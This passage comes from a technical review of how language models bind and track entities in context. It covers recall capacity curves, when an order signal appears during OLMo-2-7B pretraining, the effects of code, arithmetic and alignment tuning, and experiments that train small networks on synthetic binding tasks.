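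| Fitted curve with *β* = 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Fitted curve with *β* = 1.8 | 3.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

With the flat curve, the model recalls more pairs as the list grows. With the steep curve, it recalls fewer, as if the added pairs made the others harder to retrieve. Neither result fits a fixed number of slots. Varying the number of slots from text to text would smooth the curve, but the average number recalled would still level off. It levels off at high loads only when *β* is near 1, so some of the models could still have such a plateau.

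A better test would vary the number of pairs and their similarity separately while keeping the text the same length. If recall levels off at the same number of pairs for similar and dissimilar names, and for questions by name and by place, that would be strong evidence for a true capacity limit. If that number rises when the names are easier to tell apart, interference is the better explanation. The test should also record whether wrong answers come from the list, as Oberauer did. A model that has lost a pair should sometimes name a food that nobody in the text loves, while one that has only confused the bindings should nearly always name somebody else's food.

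## How does training produce the ability?

A language model does most of its learning in *pretraining*, where it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. This task doesn't explicitly require the model to number the facts it reads. Zhou tested ten *checkpoints* of OLMo-2-7B, copies of the model from different points in its training, to find out when the order signal appears.

### From name to order in pretraining

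Zhou repeated the reversal test, which swaps two people's facts, on these checkpoints. A cosine near 1 means that the last-token state encodes the name in the question, and a cosine near −1 means that it encodes the order of mention. The table shows seven of the ten checkpoints:

| Training tokens | Correct answers, four facts | Cosine after reversal | Variance explained by order |
|---|---|---|---|
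| 5 billion | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0% |
| 17 billion | 24.9% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 42 billion | 50.0% | −0.61 | 52% |
| 210 billion | 67.4% | −0.74 | 74% |
| 839 billion | 86.1% | −0.56 | 62% |
| 3.9 trillion | 89.2% | −0.59 | 66% |
| Released model | 92.4% | −0.78 | 71% |

The model switched from name to order within about the first 1% of pretraining, when it still answered only half the questions correctly. At 17 billion tokens it did no better than guessing among the four foods, although order already explained 29% of the query-dependent variance at the best layer. The order signal had no measurable effect on the answer at that stage, since adding the ordinal vector selected the designated fact in 16.3% of cases, compared with 16.0% for a random direction.

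The cosine of 0.98 at 5 billion tokens is not evidence of an early lexical mechanism, because the question contains the name, which can reach the last-token state without any lookup in the list. The model also almost never gave the right answer at that point in training.

The layers that use the order signal settled much later. The ordinal vector worked in some layers after 42 billion training tokens, in none at 105 billion, and in some again from 210 billion to 1.7 trillion. At 3.9 trillion, it again missed Zhou's threshold in every layer. Only the released model, which had a further stage of training, showed the full sequence without gaps: layers with a shared address, then layers where only transplanting the whole state works, then layers that contain part of the answer.

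The ordinal vector also seems to lose influence relative to the rest of the state. The text's own state sets an upper limit on the vector's success rate. At layer 16, the vector reached 86% of that limit at 210 billion training tokens, 68% at 839 billion, and 52% in the released model, with the random-direction rate subtracted throughout. This decline would occur if the name signal grew or if the order signal came to vary more from text to text. These results come from a single training run, so other models may learn in a different sequence.

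### Does code teach a model to track entities?

When GPT-3.5 succeeded on the boxes benchmark and GPT-3 failed, Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code made the difference. They couldn't test this because OpenAI had published too little about how the two models differed. Kim and colleagues therefore compared pairs of open models in which the second model is the first after additional training. The two models in a pair share their architecture, size and original training data, so any difference in accuracy must come from the additional training.

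The table shows how that training affected accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed:

| Additional training | Pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 2 and Code Llama, 13 and 70 billion parameters | consistent gain |
| Code | DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | consistent gain |
| Code | Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion | small gain, mostly after one operation |
| Code | Gemma and CodeGemma, 8 billion | small gain after one or two operations |
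| Mathematics | Llama and FLoat, 7 billion | from 4.3% to 5.9% |
| Mathematics | Code Llama and Llemma, 34 billion | from 45.5% to 47.9% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | little change |
| Mathematics | Mistral and OpenMathMistral, 7 billion | mostly a loss |

The amount of code may matter. DeepSeek-Coder had 2 trillion tokens of additional training and Code Llama had 500 billion, which could explain why, at 7 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-Coder clearly improved. Code training may also help with simple lookup, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved after code training even on boxes that no operation had affected.

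Kim and colleagues suggest that training on code helps because a programmer has to keep track of the values of variables. But comparing the pairs doesn't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training, because no model was trained on the same number of additional tokens of ordinary text. The mathematics models are only a partial control. OpenMathMistral was trained on just 1.5 gigabytes of additional data. DeepSeek-Math was trained on a more comparable 120 billion additional tokens, but it started from a model that had already been trained on code.

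Two later studies suggest that code matters less than it first appeared to. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found the tag that suppresses removed objects in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which it lists as models without code pretraining, so the tag is probably not a by-product of code. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model matched people at choosing between two continuations of a story after training on only 300 billion tokens, mostly natural language. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that code may help mainly with texts that resemble programs, such as lists of box operations.

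They also point out that Pythia's training data include some code, so their result doesn't show that a model can learn to track entities without it. A direct test would be to train identical models on the same number of tokens, with and without code, and compare how well they track entities in code and in ordinary text.

### How arithmetic tuning improves the box circuit

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of data. Prakash and colleagues studied three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B on lists of seven boxes whose contents never change. They also ran each version with only the 72 attention heads of the circuit that they had found in the original model:

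| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small added weight matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning on conversations hardly changed the accuracy, while fine-tuning on arithmetic raised it by 16 percentage points, even though arithmetic problems contain no boxes. In the arithmetic models, the original circuit alone was more accurate than the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism. The rest of the gain required other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original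 groups.

To find out which step had improved, the researchers introduced *cross-model activation patching*, which copies a state between two models that have read the same text. They ran Goat on a list of boxes and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the output of the same heads in Goat. If Llama-7B then answers more accurately, Goat's heads must produce a better output. The method requires both models to represent information in compatible ways, which is plausible here because both started from the same weights.

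Patching the Value Fetchers, which bring the object to the final token, raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the Position Transmitters, which carry the object's place in the order, also raised accuracy substantially.

The gain from patching the Position Transmitters is more informative than the gain from patching the Value Fetchers. The Value Fetchers come last in the circuit, so their output already reflects any improvement in earlier steps, and copying it comes close to copying the answer. When only the Position Transmitters are patched, Llama-7B still has to fetch the object with its own Value Fetchers, so its higher accuracy shows that the fine-tuned model sends a better signal about the object's place. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the original heads, because Prakash and colleagues patched heads from the larger circuits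 of Goat and FLoat.

The benefit of arithmetic tuning seems to depend on how the task is worded. On the boxes benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that FLoat was right on 89.3% of the boxes that no operation had affected, compared with 97.9% for Llama-7B. The list and the answer in that benchmark both have the form "Box 0 contains the car", so a model can copy the original clause. The word order in Prakash and colleagues' lists prevents this. Arithmetic tuning may therefore improve lookup without improving copying, though the prompts also differed in other ways. It is still unknown why arithmetic tuning would improve lookup.

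### What does alignment tuning change?

*Alignment tuning* trains a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OLMo-2-7B can be compared across training stages because its developers released a version from each: the base model, one trained on example answers, one trained on preferences between answers, and the final instruction-following model. All four have the same *k\** of 16 pairs in the sweep from *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*.

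Because *k\** records only the load at which recall falls below the midpoint, it can stay the same while recall changes a great deal. Suppose a test includes lists of 10 and 16 pairs, and the midpoint is 50%:

| | Recall with 10 pairs | Recall with 16 pairs | *k\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55% | 10% | 16 |
| After tuning | 90% | 45% | 16 |

In this invented example, tuning adds 35 percentage points at both loads without changing *k\**. The threshold can also stay the same when recall changes by the same proportion at every load, because the midpoint moves with the model's single-pair recall. The OLMo-2 result therefore rules out a large shift in the load at which recall crosses the midpoint, but not a change in how reliably the model recalls pairs.

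Drożdż and Heilbron found that instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points when the models had to name an object's location. Tuning didn't help when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to two continuations. In the model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on that task fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Much of the apparent benefit of tuning may therefore come from learning to answer questions.

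Kim and colleagues found that alignment tuning helped base models, especially small ones, on the boxes benchmark, even though they forced all models to answer in the required format. Learning to follow the format therefore can't explain every gain. The models with code training benefited less consistently.

### Training on binding alone

Pretraining data are too varied to show which of their properties produce the ability. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from random weights on simpler texts. Each text had two pairs followed by the first item of one pair, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network had to predict the item paired with it, here "tall". The real texts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings instead of English words, so the network had to use the text to find the answer.

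They then tested whether the networks had learned abstract binding labels like those Feng and Steinhardt described. The *flip rate* is the share of texts in which swapping the two labels inside the network changes the answer to the other attribute. It was 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. It also fell from 100% to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. The 44% is hard to interpret, because an intervention that merely made the network guess between the two attributes would flip about half the answers.

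In Li and Webb's other task, the network reads a pattern of the form ABA or ABB and has to complete a new example with different tokens. When each token always had the same role in training, accuracy on similar texts was nearly perfect, but the flip rate was close to zero. Such networks failed on reversed roles when their vocabulary was small, though training them long past high accuracy eventually raised the flip rate. Correct answers therefore came before the abstract mechanism, a clearer contrast with OLMo-2-7B, where the order signal came before reliable answers.

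Attention wasn't necessary for the binding task, since a network made only of MLP layers also had a flip rate of 100%. However, the network received each token of the short text in its own fixed slot, so this result doesn't show that such a network could handle lists of different lengths.

Longer lists take much more training. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained transformers with 1.3 to 5 million parameters on lists of *n* pairs and recorded how many training steps each needed to learn the task. Two independent implementations gave these fits for the median:

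steps ≈ 766 · *n*^2.58

steps ≈ 667 · *n*^2.12

Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the training time by about 6 in the first implementation and 4.3 in the second. The exponent is uncertain, since the second implementation's figure for eight pairs comes from only two runs, and leaving it out lowers that implementation's exponent to 1.7. Success also depended heavily on the random starting point, varying about nine times as much between starting points as it would by chance alone.

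Both fits leave out runs that didn't learn the task within the available time. This makes the median at any one load too low or leaves it unchanged, but it can bias the exponent in either direction. Suppose five runs with four pairs need 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 steps, and five runs with eight pairs need 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000:

| Runs that hit the time limit | Median, four pairs | Median, eight pairs | Exponent |
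|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| The two slowest with eight pairs | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 |
| The two slowest with four pairs | 8,000 | 40,000 | 2.3 |

The last case could arise if researchers gave the shorter lists a much shorter time limit. Correcting the bias would require knowing the time limits and the share of runs that succeeded at each load.

Training on the task can give even a tiny model some capacity. A transformer with about 5 million parameters learned lists of up to roughly 3.7 pairs, a figure interpolated from 400 runs. The K50 line gives an impossible 0.14 pairs for a model this size. The first figure is 26 times the second, but this ratio doesn't measure the benefit of direct training, because the first describes how often training succeeds and the second describes how recall declines.

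### When do lookup by name and by pointer appear?

No study has yet shown when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms develop during pretraining. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found them in fully trained models. Zhou followed a model through training but tested only the order signal. Li and Webb used lists of two pairs, in which a label could stand for an order number or for something more abstract. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) examines how binding emerges during training on synthetic programs, but it was published before the three-way test.

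Some evidence suggests that training can change which mechanism dominates. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text relied mainly on position. Training on images shifted it towards lookup by name and improved its performance on inputs unlike its training data. Adding noise during text training produced a mixture of the two. A pointer was of little use in this task because the entity in the question always came before the answer in the text.

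Researchers could settle the timing by running the three-way transplant on OLMo-2-7B's checkpoints with lists of twenty groups. They would need questions such as "What does Tim love?" to detect lookup by name and "Who loves tea?" to detect the pointer. If the name's influence grows after 210 billion tokens of training, that growth could also explain why the ordinal vector produces a shrinking share of its possible effect.
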